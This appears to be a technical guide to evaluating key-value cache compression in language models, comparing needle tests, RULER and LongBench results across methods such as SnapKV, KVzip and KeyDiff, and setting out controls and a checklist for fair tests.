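| MRCR v2, eight needles | 256,000–512,000 | GPT-6 Astra, 100.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 91.5 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | 512,000–1 million | GPT-6 Astra, 96.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 73.8 |
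| GraphWalks, BFS | 256,000 | Claude Mythos 5, 91.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, BFS | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5, 79.4 | Claude Opus 4.8, 68.1 |
| OOLONG-synth | 40,000 | GPT-5.4, 60.0 | Qwen3.6-35B, 38.8 |

The MRCR figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The page compares Astra with Claude and Gemini models on many other tests but gives MRCR scores only for two OpenAI models, so it doesn't show which developer leads on MRCR. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across several reasoning-effort settings, which slightly favours the model.

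The GraphWalks figures are from Agentpedia, which took them from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. The OOLONG-synth scores are Sandlund's.

MRCR v2 with eight needles is saturated for GPT-6 Astra up to 512,000 tokens and nearly so up to a million. The parents version of GraphWalks, which requires finding all the links to one point, is also near its maximum, with Mythos 5 scoring 97.5 at a million tokens. The BFS version, which requires following links outwards step by step, still leaves Mythos 5 20 points of room at that length. OOLONG-synth leaves the most room, although that result comes from GPT-5.4, an older model, on an input of only 40,000 tokens.

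A test on which GPT-6 Astra scores near the maximum may still be hard enough for the model someone wants to compress. Compression researchers mostly use small open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which did badly even on RULER's aggregation tasks at 128,000 tokens.

Saturation also depends on how much the model may write before it answers. GPT-4o failed Yu and colleagues' résumé test completely when it answered directly, but usually passed when it used the longest written-out method. A tester can make a saturated retrieval test harder by requiring a direct answer, provided that people will also use the model that way. If they will let it reason at length, a test that is still difficult with reasoning is more relevant.

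### How well needle scores predict other tasks

Yen and colleagues tested 59 models on seven kinds of tasks, including answering questions from retrieved passages, citing sources, ranking passages by relevance, answering questions about whole books, and summarizing. They found that scores on synthetic tasks like the needle test do not reliably predict scores on the more realistic ones.

Saturation explains part of this. A correlation measures whether models that do better on one test also do better on another, and if nearly every model scores 100 on the first, there are few differences to compare. Yen and colleagues ran six leading 2024 models on 128,000-token inputs, and the plain needle test was saturated for almost all of them.

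Harder synthetic tests can still give misleading rankings. On RULER, the same six models ranked in an unexpected order, with Gemini 1.5 Flash above the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. On ∞Bench, another long-input benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Some needle tasks correlated better than others with performance on realistic work. For their own benchmark, Yen and colleagues kept four synthetic tasks that correlated well with applications. Three come from RULER: finding a number among lookalike needles, finding a code among lookalike codes, and finding several values for one key. The fourth is a look-up in a long list of key–value pairs. Unlike the plain needle test, all four require the model to distinguish the right entry from similar ones or to find more than one.

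The realistic tasks also correlated poorly with one another, so no single one can stand in for the rest. If a tester has time for only one kind, Yen and colleagues recommend questions about retrieved passages, which are easy to run and better at predicting the others. For a single-fact question, they search Wikipedia for passages that resemble the question but don't contain the answer, add enough of them to reach the chosen length, and place the passage with the answer at six evenly spaced positions in turn. The tester can therefore control both length and position, and the distractors are harder than RULER's random paragraphs. But a model may remember the facts, so the tester should also run the questions without the passages, as with HotpotQA.

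These correlations are between different models. Someone compressing a single model needs to know whether its needle score falls when its other abilities do. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRA*, give a case where it doesn't. Their method rotates the keys and values into coordinates in which a few numbers carry most of the information, then uses most of the bits to store those few. With its cache compressed about twelvefold, Llama 3.1 8B still found every needle in the single-needle test, so that test alone would have missed the losses on other tasks. The average on eight LongBench tasks fell from 53.2 to 45.2 at 12.2× compression, and the score on one of them, a set of questions about research papers called Qasper, fell from 46.4 to 31.5.

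### Needle tests on compressed caches

The plain needle test is too easy to rank strong models with full caches, but a needle test can still expose large differences between compressed caches. Khalaf and colleagues found that every method they compared scored close to the maximum on shorter passkeys, so they hid a 64-digit number in Paul Graham's essays. They placed it at ten depths in inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, with ten samples for each combination of depth and length, and counted an answer as correct only if all 64 digits matched.

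At 5× compression, which leaves a fifth of the original bytes, Llama 3.1 8B's average scores were:

| Cache | Average over the grid |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 0.99 |
| AnchorKV | 0.94 |
| AdaKV, the best eviction method | 0.18 |

AnchorKV stores a small number of tokens exactly and represents each of the others as a scaled copy of the most similar stored token, with small corrections where they matter most. The cache therefore keeps some information about every token. AdaKV scores tokens much as SnapKV does but gives each head its own share of the budget.

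All methods in the grid scored perfectly when the needle came just before the question, because they all keep the most recent tokens unchanged. That row is a tenth of the grid, so it accounts for 0.10 of AdaKV's 0.18. Over the other nine depths, AdaKV must have found the number only about 9% of the time. At 10× compression, the eviction methods scored almost zero unless the needle was in the most recent text. If a test placed its needles only at the end, all the methods would have scored perfectly.

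This test is probably so much harsher than the usual one because its needle is longer. If a token holds three digits, a seven-digit number takes 3 tokens and a 64-digit number takes 22, and losing any one of them makes the answer wrong. If each token survived eviction independently with probability 0.95, the short number would survive intact 86% of the time and the long one 32%. The eviction rule also chooses which tokens to keep before the model starts writing. At that point the model may attend mainly to the digits it needs first, so the later ones can look unimportant.

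An eviction method that scores near zero may therefore still keep a needle's opening digits, or a short name or date, which would be enough for many real questions. The near-zero score matters most for people who need exact copies of long strings, such as account numbers or passages of code. Khalaf and colleagues chose this test to showcase their own method, and ran its rivals with default settings.

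Each cell of the grid contains only ten samples. Ten correct answers out of ten are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 26%, so the broad pattern is reliable but a single cell isn't. AnchorKV's few weak cells were all among the early needles in the longest inputs, which is stronger evidence of a real weakness than one weak cell would be.

RULER's needle tasks show the same effect of needle length. These are scores from Khalaf and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B at 32,000 tokens, with 100 examples per task:

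| RULER task | Full cache | SnapKV, 5× | SnapKV, 20× | TurboQuant, 4.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Needle with a code | 100 | 29 | 2 | 100 |
| Multi-key, codes | 99 | 76 | 6 | 89 |
| Common words | 27.2 | 13.4 | 2.5 | 19.5 |

At 20× compression, which keeps 5% of the cache, SnapKV answered every plain-needle question correctly. Replacing the seven-digit number with a 32-digit code, with the rest of the task unchanged, reduced its score to two correct answers out of 100.

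TurboQuant, which rotates the numbers before storing them in about 3.5 bits each, did well at finding a single code but was weaker at finding one among similar codes. We would expect this from a method that keeps every token but stores it less precisely. Khalaf and colleagues had to reproduce TurboQuant from community code, so its developers might get different scores.

Longer inputs made the test easier for SnapKV and harder for TurboQuant. On the single code at 5×, SnapKV's score rose from 29 at 32,000 tokens to 56 at 64,000 and 84 at 96,000. SnapKV keeps a fifth of the tokens at this setting, so it keeps more of them from a longer input and probably had more room for the code, which stays the same size. On the lookalike codes, TurboQuant's score fell from 89 to 64 and then to 32, although the full cache still scored 95 at the longest length. Longer inputs contained more lookalikes, and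 a small error in the stored numbers could make the model pick any of them. Weaknesses in eviction may therefore be easier to detect with a moderate length and a small budget, and weaknesses in quantization with the longest input that the full-cache model can handle.

Zhang and colleagues compared quantization methods more directly, using grids of six lengths from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and seven depths. They planted either one or four codes as needles and scored the share the model returned. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, existing methods that store each number in about 2 bits (KIVI, TurboQuant and PolarQuant) began to miss single needles. They did much worse with four needles, especially on longer inputs. Two-bit storage is especially vulnerable to outliers because it has only four levels per number.

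With a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the single-needle grid could not show a difference because the full cache and every SPECTRA setting scored 100%. The four-needle grid was hard enough to avoid this ceiling. The full cache scored 76% on it, and the compressed versions scored 79% to 82%. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model's retrieval, so the small gain suggests that the scores are noisy. The four-needle result supports only the conclusion that SPECTRA did no large damage to retrieval at these lengths, at compression of up to about 6×.

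### A rule for choosing

For somebody comparing two whole models, a useful test is one on which neither scores close to the maximum or the minimum. A compressed model needs a different rule, because a reference score near 100 is an advantage: it leaves the most room for the compressed score to fall. The danger is a test so easy that even a badly damaged model passes it. A tester can check for both problems before running the comparison that matters:

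1. **Start from the use.** Choose tasks with the demands that the model's users will make. Someone who will ask for every key holder in a case file needs a test of several separate facts, and someone who will ask for totals needs aggregation.
2. **Run the full-cache model.** If it scores near zero, or no better than it does without the documents, make the task easier by shortening the input or asking for fewer facts.
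3. **Run the same model with far too much compression.** Use the same kind of method as the one under test, with a budget or number of bits that should certainly do harm. If the score barely falls, make the task harder: use longer needles, add lookalikes, ask for more facts at once, or remove the words that the needle shares with the question.
4. **Run the compression settings you are considering.** The scores from steps 2 and 3 show how far the result can move, and so how much a small drop might mean.

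Suppose the tester is considering SnapKV for Llama 3.1 8B. The plain needle test fails at step 3 because the model still scored 100 at 20× compression. The common words test at 96,000 tokens fails at step 2, with a full-cache score of 0.3. The needle test with a code passes both checks, scoring 100 with the full cache and 2 at 20× compression, so it can show whether a milder setting keeps long strings intact. Measuring whether the model still combines them needs a separate test that goes through the same checks.

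## Setting up a fair test of a compressed model

The set-up of a test can change the scores more than the compression method does. In *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on RULER with its full, uncompressed cache. The score fell from 89.7% to 61.1% when they replaced one software routine for computing attention with another. Most of the gaps they found between compression methods and very simple baselines were smaller than that.

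### When to compress

A method can delete cache entries once, after the model has read the prompt, or keep deleting them while the model writes its answer.

Compressing the cache after the model has read the input leaves less to reread for each new token, so the model writes faster. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference*, using Llama 3.1 8B with 128,000 tokens of input and keeping a fifth of the cache. The time per output token fell from 0.081 to 0.028 seconds, so a 300-token answer would take about 8 seconds instead of 24. Peak memory fell from 61.5 GB to 36 GB, which left room for a second request on an 80 GB graphics processor.

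Peak memory use depends on how early cache entries are deleted. Feng and colleagues deleted them layer by layer while the model read the prompt, so the server never held the whole cache. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, deleted them only after the model had read the full prompt. They point out that this saves neither computation nor temporary memory during reading.

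Compressing the cache while the model writes matters when the answer is much longer than the prompt. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematics questions of about 200 tokens that lead to more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the reasoning would take up 1.3 GB and the question 26 MB, so compressing only the prompt would save almost nothing. The warehouse file's cache is already 16.8 GB, so the same reasoning would add relatively little to it.

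Most LongBench and RULER tasks have short answers, so they test compression after the model has read the input. Testing a method meant for long reasoning requires tasks with long answers, such as the competition mathematics problems that Hwang's and Wang's teams both used. If a reasoning model is allowed to think at length on RULER, the tester should state whether the compression method also deletes parts of that reasoning.

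### Before or after the question

Compression is "query-aware" if the question is already in the prompt when the method chooses what to delete, and "query-agnostic" if the question comes afterwards. SnapKV is normally query-aware, while KVzip is query-agnostic.

SnapKV, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), works in four steps:

1. The model reads the whole prompt, with the question at the end.
2. For every earlier token, SnapKV adds up the attention it receives from the last few tokens of the prompt (32 in the LongBench runs).
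3. It smooths these totals, so that a high-scoring token also raises the scores of its neighbours. Without this step, the cache might keep only the country code of a phone number, and the model would invent the rest.
4. Each attention head keeps its highest-scoring entries and all the entries for the last few tokens. SnapKV deletes the others.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KVzip*, estimate how much each entry would help the model to repeat the document:

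1. The model reads the document without any question and stores the full cache.
2. The program adds an instruction to repeat the previous text, followed by the document itself, in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the program supplies the repetition.
3. KVzip gives each entry the highest attention weight it receives from any token during the repetition.
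4. It deletes the entries with the lowest scores. The question arrives only after this.

The idea is that an entry the model hardly uses when repeating the text is unlikely to matter for a question about it. The model has to repeat the whole document for this to work. When Kim's team scored entries using only the first or last tenth of the document, the compressed model did worse.

The result of a needle test can depend on whether the question comes before or after compression. If the prompt ends with "What is the magic number for *harbour*?", the last 32 tokens, which SnapKV uses to choose what to keep, contain the word "harbour". That word draws attention to the needle, and SnapKV only has to keep that one sentence. If the question comes after compression, the last 32 tokens are the end of a Paul Graham essay, and nothing in them favours the needle.

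Luo and colleagues measured the difference on RULER inputs of about 8,000 tokens. They ran the same methods at the same budgets with and without the question visible, and compared each method with the best of three simple rules. SnapKV beat the best simple rule by 13 points on average with the question visible and lost to it by 7 points without it. KeyDiff, whose scoring formula does not involve the question, changed by only about one point. The more weight a method's formula gave to the question, the more its score depended on the question being visible, though Luo and colleagues caution that six methods are too few to establish a law.

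Moving the question to the start of the prompt doesn't make a test query-agnostic. Li's team found that SnapKV identifies much the same tokens as important whether the question comes before or after the document.

The right order depends on how people will use the model. If they ask one question about each document, a query-aware test is fair. If an investigator asks 50 questions about one case file, SnapKV needs the model to read the file 50 times. KVzip's scoring takes about as much computation as two extra readings, so its total is about three readings however many questions follow, and it needs less computation than SnapKV from the fourth question on. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) approximates KVzip's scores from values the model already computes while reading, which reduces the compression overhead by a factor of 1.7 to 19.6.

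The investigator could also reuse the cache that SnapKV compressed for the first question to answer later ones. When Kim's team tried this, accuracy on the later questions fell sharply. Testing this use therefore requires asking several questions per document and reporting the scores for later questions separately.

SnapKV is query-aware and KVzip is not, so a table that ranks them against each other compares methods that had different information. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026) at least marks the query-aware methods with a dagger. *ResKV* (2026) tests both orders, which is better when the use isn't known.

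### Stating how much is left

Suppose a method reduces the case file's cache from 128,000 tokens to 12,800. Papers may describe this as 10% kept, 90% removed or 10× compression. If $k$ is the share kept, then

$$\text{share removed} = 1 - k, \qquad \text{factor} = \frac{1}{k}$$

"Compression ratio" can mean any of the three. *EchoKV* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the compressed size divided by the full size, so a ratio of 0.7 keeps 70% of the cache. Hwang and colleagues define it as the fraction of entries evicted, so 0.7 keeps 30%. The two definitions agree only at 0.5, and at 0.7 the first leaves nearly 12 GB of the case file's cache while the second leaves about 5 GB.

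Even closely related papers define the compression ratio differently. KVzip's ratio is the share kept, but *KVzap* (Jégou and Jeblick, 2026), which trains a small network to imitate KVzip's scores, uses the share removed. The SnapKV paper by Li's team uses all three forms: a "compression rate" $p$ that sets the share kept, a "compression rate of 92%" that means the share removed, and a "380x compression ratio".

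Three further details can make equal-looking ratios unequal.

Feng and colleagues kept 40% of the entries and then stored each number in 4 bits instead of 16. That leaves 40% of the tokens but only 10% of the memory, before any overhead. A comparison between eviction and quantization therefore has to measure size in bytes.

ThinK, one of the methods that Ji and colleagues tested, shrinks only the keys. Values make up half of the cache, so ThinK can't reach a ratio of 0.5. Ji and colleagues included it in their results for 0.5 but ran it at 0.6, which they disclosed.

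A method's compression ratio can vary with the input. KVzap deletes every entry whose score is below a fixed threshold, so the share it removes varies by up to 20% across prompts. A method that keeps a fixed number of tokens compresses longer inputs more, so the ratio ranged from 2× to 32× when Li's team kept 4,096 tokens.

Averaging compression factors across inputs can overstate the compression. If a method keeps 50% of one input and 10% of another of the same length, the factors are 2× and 10×, which average to 6×. But the method has kept 30% of the total, so the overall factor is only about 3.3×. Dividing the total original bytes by the total compressed bytes gives this overall factor.

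### Inputs cut before compression starts

Some testers limit input length to save time and memory. In *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, Zhang and colleagues capped LongBench inputs at 8,192 tokens and kept 5% or 10% of the cache. Ji and colleagues instead ran LongBench at each model's maximum length.

A HotpotQA input averages about 12,200 tokens, so the cap leaves roughly 67% of it. If the program cuts the middle, as LongBench does, each of the two supporting passages has about a 67% chance of remaining, and both remain in about 45% of questions. In the other 55%, truncation removes at least one supporting passage before compression starts.

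This makes compression look less harmful than it is. Suppose the full-cache model answers 80% of questions correctly when it has both passages, and compression lowers this to 60%. Without both passages, either version answers 25% correctly from memory or from partial evidence. Their scores are then

$$0.45 \times 80 + 0.55 \times 25 \approx 50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.45 \times 60 + 0.55 \times 25 \approx 41$$

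Compression lowered the score by 20 points on the questions it could affect, but the reported drop is 9 points. Comparing the capped, compressed model with an uncapped full-cache model is the opposite mistake, because losses caused by the cap would be attributed to compression.

The cap also changes what the budget means. Ten percent of 8,192 tokens is 819 tokens, which is 6.7% of the original document.

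If the model's window is large enough, it is simplest not to cap input length. Otherwise, the tester can drop the items that don't fit or report them separately, and should say how many items are affected in each dataset. A cap does no harm on a dataset whose inputs are all shorter.

RULER inputs can also accidentally be too long for the model. Luo and colleagues generated inputs with a nominal length of 8,192 tokens, but because token counts vary between tokenizers, these exceeded the limit of Google's Gemma 2 by up to 30%. The model scored zero on seven of the 13 tasks even without compression. Generating the inputs with the tested model's own tokenizer, and then counting the tokens in the finished prompts, prevents the overrun.

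### Entries that every method keeps

Most eviction methods protect certain tokens whatever their scores.

Many compression methods always keep the cache entries for the first few tokens of an input, because models attend strongly to those tokens. KVzip keeps the entries for the whole system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

Jégou and Jeblick always keep the last 128 tokens. Without this rule, their score on LongBench's code-completion dataset, LCC, fell from 62.5 to 28.4. Keeping the last 512 tokens gave no further gain.

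In a query-agnostic test, the question arrives after compression, so the model sees all of it. In a query-aware test, the question is in the prompt during compression. SnapKV is only guaranteed to keep the last few tokens of the prompt, so it could drop the beginning of a long question.

A compression method is most likely to lose the question when it compresses while the model is writing its answer. Wang and colleagues compared several methods in this setting and found that most of the differences between them came from whether they kept the prompt. When they changed SnapKV to protect the prompt, its score on a set of hard science questions rose by as much as 22.5 points. A comparison that protects the prompt for one method but not another therefore mostly measures the effect of that protection.

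Protected tokens should count towards the budget, as Hwang and colleagues require. With an input of 8,192 tokens and a budget of 5%, a method may keep 409 tokens. Protecting the last 128 uses almost a third of them. If a tester leaves those 128 out of the count, the method keeps 537 tokens, or 6.6% of the input, which gives it a hidden advantage over methods that keep only 409.

Under this rule, long prompts can leave much less room for reasoning. On the programming problems Wang and colleagues used, the longest prompts took up as much as half of the budget.

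Methods also divide the budget differently among layers and heads. To compare scoring rules fairly, Kim's team gave the rival methods the same flexible division that KVzip uses. When choosing a method for use, each one can keep its own division, but the comparison won't identify which part of the winning method made the difference. To explain a result, Zhang and colleagues therefore hold the scoring window, the budget and its division fixed, and change one part at a time.

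### Four controls

A fair test needs its own run with the full cache instead of a score from another paper. For Llama 3.1 8B with its full cache on RULER at 16,000 tokens, Hwang and colleagues report 75.0, Jégou and Jeblick 93.4, and *A Simple Plug-in* 94.5. The three papers name the same model and benchmark, so the gap of almost 20 points must come from the set-up. Comparing a compressed score from one paper with a full-cache score from another could therefore show a large loss or gain that doesn't exist.

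The full-cache run needs to use the same attention routine, prompts and items as the compressed runs. H2O, an older eviction method, needs a slower attention routine than the other methods Luo and colleagues compared. That routine lowered scores by more than H2O's whole deficit, so Luo and colleagues withdrew their ranking of H2O.

A full-cache model can also fail for reasons that compression removes. In one example from Kim's team, Llama 3.1 8B with its full cache refused to give a person's phone number that was in the text, but gave it when KVzip had reduced the cache to 40% of its original size. A needle test would count that as an improvement, although the model had stopped protecting private information.

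Giving the model **the question alone** measures how well it does without the context, as withholding LongBench's documents does. In *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), models scored about 3% on RULER with no context and around 95% with all of it. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles, the scores were 36.8% and 71.1%. RULER's no-context score is so low that this control mainly catches errors in the set-up, but on QuALITY it shows that a compressed model scoring 40% has kept only about a tenth of the gain from having the articles.

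Keeping only the most recent text is the simplest rule. Luo and colleagues also kept the first few tokens, and this version was the best of their three simple rules in 27 of 36 query-agnostic comparisons. If a more complicated method can't beat this baseline, either the method doesn't help or the evidence is near the end of the input.

**Random eviction at the same budget** shows whether a method's scores choose which entries to keep better than chance does. It needs to protect the same tokens as the method under test. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% when Wang and colleagues randomly deleted cache entries during generation, and 87.4% when they also protected the prompt. Random deletion with the prompt protected matched or beat every scoring method they ran on that model and dataset. They argue that earlier papers made their own methods look good by comparing them with random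 eviction that did not protect the question.

Random eviction also has two versions. One deletes the same tokens from all heads, and the other lets each head choose separately. With a 10% budget, a token has a 10% chance of being kept in the first version. In the second, at least one of the 8 key-value heads in a layer keeps it with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$. Wang and colleagues found that a model rarely retrieves a fact that only one head has kept but usually retrieves one that several heads have kept, so the two versions can give very different scores. Reports should state which version the tester used.

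### What a smaller test can leave out

A full evaluation can take a lot of compute. Feng and colleagues estimate that one full run of RULER at 32,000 tokens takes about 9 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Testing all their methods, compression rates and models would have taken an estimated 864 GPU hours, or 96 such runs.

They ran every method on two needle tasks, but ran all 13 RULER tasks only on one model at two budgets, with their own two methods and the strongest rival. Including the full-cache run, that makes seven runs, or about 63 GPU hours. Saving compute this way is sensible, but the other rivals have no scores on variable tracking or word counting, so the paper can't show whether any of them does better on those tasks.

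A tester with little computing time can cut:

- **Methods**, after a small trial run that includes all of them.
- **Budgets**, down to the planned one, a milder one and one harsh enough to cause clear damage.
- **Near-duplicate tasks**, such as several kinds of single-needle test.
- **Questions at the longest lengths.** *A Simple Plug-in* used 650 RULER questions at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, 325 at 64,000 and 195 at 128,000. That leaves 15 questions per task at the longest length, enough to catch a collapse but not a small loss.
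- **Repeated reading**, in query-agnostic tests, by asking several questions about each compressed document.

A fair test must keep the full-cache run, the simple controls at the planned budget, and tasks that reflect what users will ask of the model. Dropping the chain and aggregation tasks because they are slow would leave only a needle test. Every method must also answer the same questions, because otherwise one could score higher by getting easier ones.

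Failed runs can unintentionally shrink a test. Luo and colleagues found 331 results missing because of out-of-memory failures. In their early, incomplete results, whether the published methods beat simple rules seemed to depend on the model. This finding disappeared once they had filled the gaps and added the remaining methods.

### Checklist for a report

The examples describe an imaginary test of KVzip for the warehouse investigator.

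| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, tokenizer and attention routine | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its own tokenizer, FlashAttention-2 for every run |
| Benchmark, tasks and number of items | RULER, all 13 tasks at 32,000 tokens, 100 questions each, one fixed random seed |
| Length cap, and how many inputs it cut | No cap; the longest prompt fits in the window |
| When compression happens | Once, after the model has read the whole document |
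| Position of the question | Added after compression |
| Amount of compression, in bytes | 10% kept = 90% removed = 10×, the same for every input |
| Protected tokens, and whether they count | System prompt, counted in the 10% |
| Division of the budget | Flexible across heads and layers, the same for every eviction method |
| Prompt format and length of answer | RULER's answer prefix, no written-out reasoning, the same output limit for every run |
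| Scores of the controls | Full cache; question alone; start and most recent text at 10%; random eviction at 10% with the same protected tokens |
| Scores by task | All 13, as well as the average |
| Cost of compression | Scoring time, peak memory and time per output token |
| Failed or missing runs | None, after rerunning those that exhausted the memory |
| What the tester left out, and why | Inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, for lack of computing time |

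## What compression studies have found on RULER and LongBench

Bai and colleagues ran a small compression experiment when they introduced LongBench in 2023, shortening the text and leaving the cache alone. In one version, a search program picked the chunks of each document that best matched the question, and the model read only those. Question-answering scores changed by −2%, +21% and −5% for the three models tested. We would expect a gain as large as 21% from a model whose window is too small for the documents, because LongBench otherwise cuts out the middle of a document that doesn't fit, whatever it contains. A model that can already read the whole document has little to gain and loses whatever the search missed. In the other version, the model read summaries instead of the text, which helped on only one dataset.

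Studies of KV-cache compression from 2025 and 2026 report scores for each task, which show which tasks degrade first. Most use models with about 8 billion parameters and RULER inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

### Real text compresses less

KVzap, a network that approximates KVzip's scores, deletes every cache entry whose score is below a fixed threshold. The table gives the scores Jégou and Jeblick report with the full cache and with KVzap, with the share of the cache that KVzap removed in brackets.

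| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.3 → 95.1 (74%) | 95.7 → 95.6 (68%) | 95.7 → 96.0 (68%) |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.0 → 92.8 (72%) | 93.4 → 93.3 (70%) | 95.2 → 95.0 (65%) |
| LongBench | 46.7 → 46.5 (66%) | 45.3 → 44.7 (62%) | 50.6 → 50.4 (57%) |

No average fell by more than 0.6 points. These averages come from the best of several settings for each model, so choosing a setting in advance might give slightly worse results.

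At the same threshold, KVzap kept 26% of Qwen3-8B's cache on short RULER inputs and 34% on LongBench. Jégou and Jeblick attribute the difference to LongBench's real documents, which contain more information per token than RULER's repetitive, generated inputs.

Repetitive filler can make retrieval much easier to preserve under compression, as two of RULER's tasks show. The passkey and plain needle tasks differ only in their filler: the passkey task repeats five sentences, and the plain needle task uses essays. Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026), in *KV2*, ran both at 16,000 tokens using KVzip with a 2% budget. Llama 3.1 8B scored 100 on the passkey and 2 on the plain needle, and Qwen3-8B scored 100 and 0.

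KVzip keeps the cache entries that the model uses when it repeats the document. The model can reproduce five hundred repeats of a sentence from one copy, so repeated filler uses very little of the cache budget and leaves plenty of room for the needle. When the filler is an essay, every sentence is new, so the filler needs more of the budget and leaves less for the needle.

Variable tracking uses the same five sentences as filler, and compression lowers its scores almost as little. With KVzip at a budget of 0.5%, or about 80 entries per head on average, Qwen3-8B still scored 95.8 on it, against an average of 18.7 over all 13 tasks. The compressor also received the task's instructions and worked example, which describe what to look for, but not the question. Most sentences in a case file are new, despite its repeated letterheads and standard clauses, so the plain needle is a better guide to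 it than the passkey.

### The first RULER tasks to fail

*One Distribution, Two Channels* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CORE and reports scores for every RULER task. Its results can be compared with those in the KV2 paper because both teams used NVIDIA's KVPress software with the same model and context length, and the methods they both tested got nearly the same averages. KeyDiff, for example, scored 74.8 in one paper and 74.9 in the other.

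The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B at 16,000 tokens with a quarter of the cache. The SnapKV and CORE columns come from Liu's team and the rest from Wesch's.

| RULER task | Full cache | SnapKV | KeyDiff | KVzip | KV2 | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 100 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Plain needle | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Needle with a code | 100 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 34 |
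| Multi-key, four needles | 100 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| Multi-key, words and numbers | 100 | 16 | 27 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Multi-key, codes | 99 | 3 | 0 | 99 | 60 | 12 |
| Multi-value | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 75 |
| Multi-query | 99 | 57 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| Variable tracking | 100 | 69 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Common words | 89 | 36 | 71 | 88 | 88 | 89 |
| Frequent words | 90 | 85 | 88 | 88 | 89 | 89 |
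| One-hop questions | 81 | 33 | 45 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Two-hop questions | 57 | 37 | 46 | 54 | 53 | 57 |
| All 13 | 93.4 | 48.6 | 74.9 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 75.0 |

KeyDiff and CORE have almost the same average but fail on different tasks. KeyDiff finds every code hidden in essays and almost every number when there are four to return, but it can't find a code among similar codes and loses nearly half of its score on one-hop questions. CORE answers questions and counts words about as well as the full cache, but it loses two thirds of the single codes and a quarter or more of the numbers in the multi-value and multi-query tasks. KeyDiff would probably be better for an investigator who wants the names of all the key holders. CORE would probably be better for one who asks ordinary questions about the text.

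The way each method chooses its entries explains much of this:

- **KeyDiff** keeps the tokens whose keys are most unlike the rest. A code in the middle of an essay is unusual, so it stays. In an input made only of codes, none of them is unusual.
- **SnapKV** had no question to go by, because these tests add it after compression, so the end of the document decided what to keep.
- **KV2** combines two ideas. It uses KeyDiff to pick a few distinctive tokens, has the model reread only those, and keeps the entries they attend to. Distinctive tokens are a poor sample when the input is full of lookalikes.
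- **CORE** trains a small network to choose entries that are both relevant and different from one another, and sums up the deleted entries in a small extra memory. A 32-digit code needs many neighbouring tokens to survive, and a summary is unlikely to preserve its exact digits.

Most eviction methods lose accuracy first on the lookalike codes. KeyDiff's score on them fell from 99 to 43 when it removed only a quarter of the cache. The whole input consists of needles, and the question could ask for any of them. If every head had to keep the same tokens, a 25% budget could hold only about a quarter of the pairs. KVzip's score of 99 therefore depends on dividing the budget unevenly, with more space for heads that help to copy codes and less for heads that don't. In KVPress, KeyDiff keeps the same number of entries in every head.

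Liu and colleagues report that CORE had the highest RULER average in all 12 settings they tried at 75% and 90% removal, across three models and two input lengths. They did not compare it with KVzip or KV2. On Llama 3.1 8B at 16,000 tokens, CORE scored 75.0 at 75% removal and 68.5 at 90%. In tests by Wesch's team at the same settings, KVzip scored 92.6 and 82.4 and KV2 scored 89.5 and 75.7, so CORE is not the strongest method on RULER scores alone. However, CORE can keep compressing while the model writes, whereas KVzip can't and also has to reread the document.

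### How averaging loses a needle

The same lookalike tasks determine the result of a comparison by Feng and colleagues, who ran all 13 RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 20% of the cache. Their method, DefensiveKV, averaged 84.9. CriticalKV, the best earlier method they tested, averaged 66.6, and the full cache averaged 90.0.

| RULER task, 32,000 tokens | Full cache | CriticalKV | DefensiveKV |
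|---|---|---|---|
| Needle with a code | 100 | 42 | 97 |
| Multi-key, four needles | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Multi-key, words and numbers | 100 | 29 | 87 |
| Multi-key, codes | 99 | 19 | 97 |
| Multi-value | 99 | 94 | 98 |
| Multi-query | 99 | 95 | 99 |

Three of these tasks (the single code and the two with only needles as filler) account for 14.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the two averages.

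Both methods use the last 32 tokens of the document to score every earlier cache entry, before the question appears. CriticalKV averages the 32 scores, while DefensiveKV takes the highest. Suppose one entry scores 0.32 from a single token and 0 from the other 31, while another scores 0.02 from all of them. The first entry has a lower average (0.01 against 0.02) but a higher maximum (0.32 against 0.02), so CriticalKV ranks the second entry higher and DefensiveKV ranks the first higher. A digit in the middle of a code is likely to matter a great deal at one moment and not at all at others, and averaging discards entries like this.

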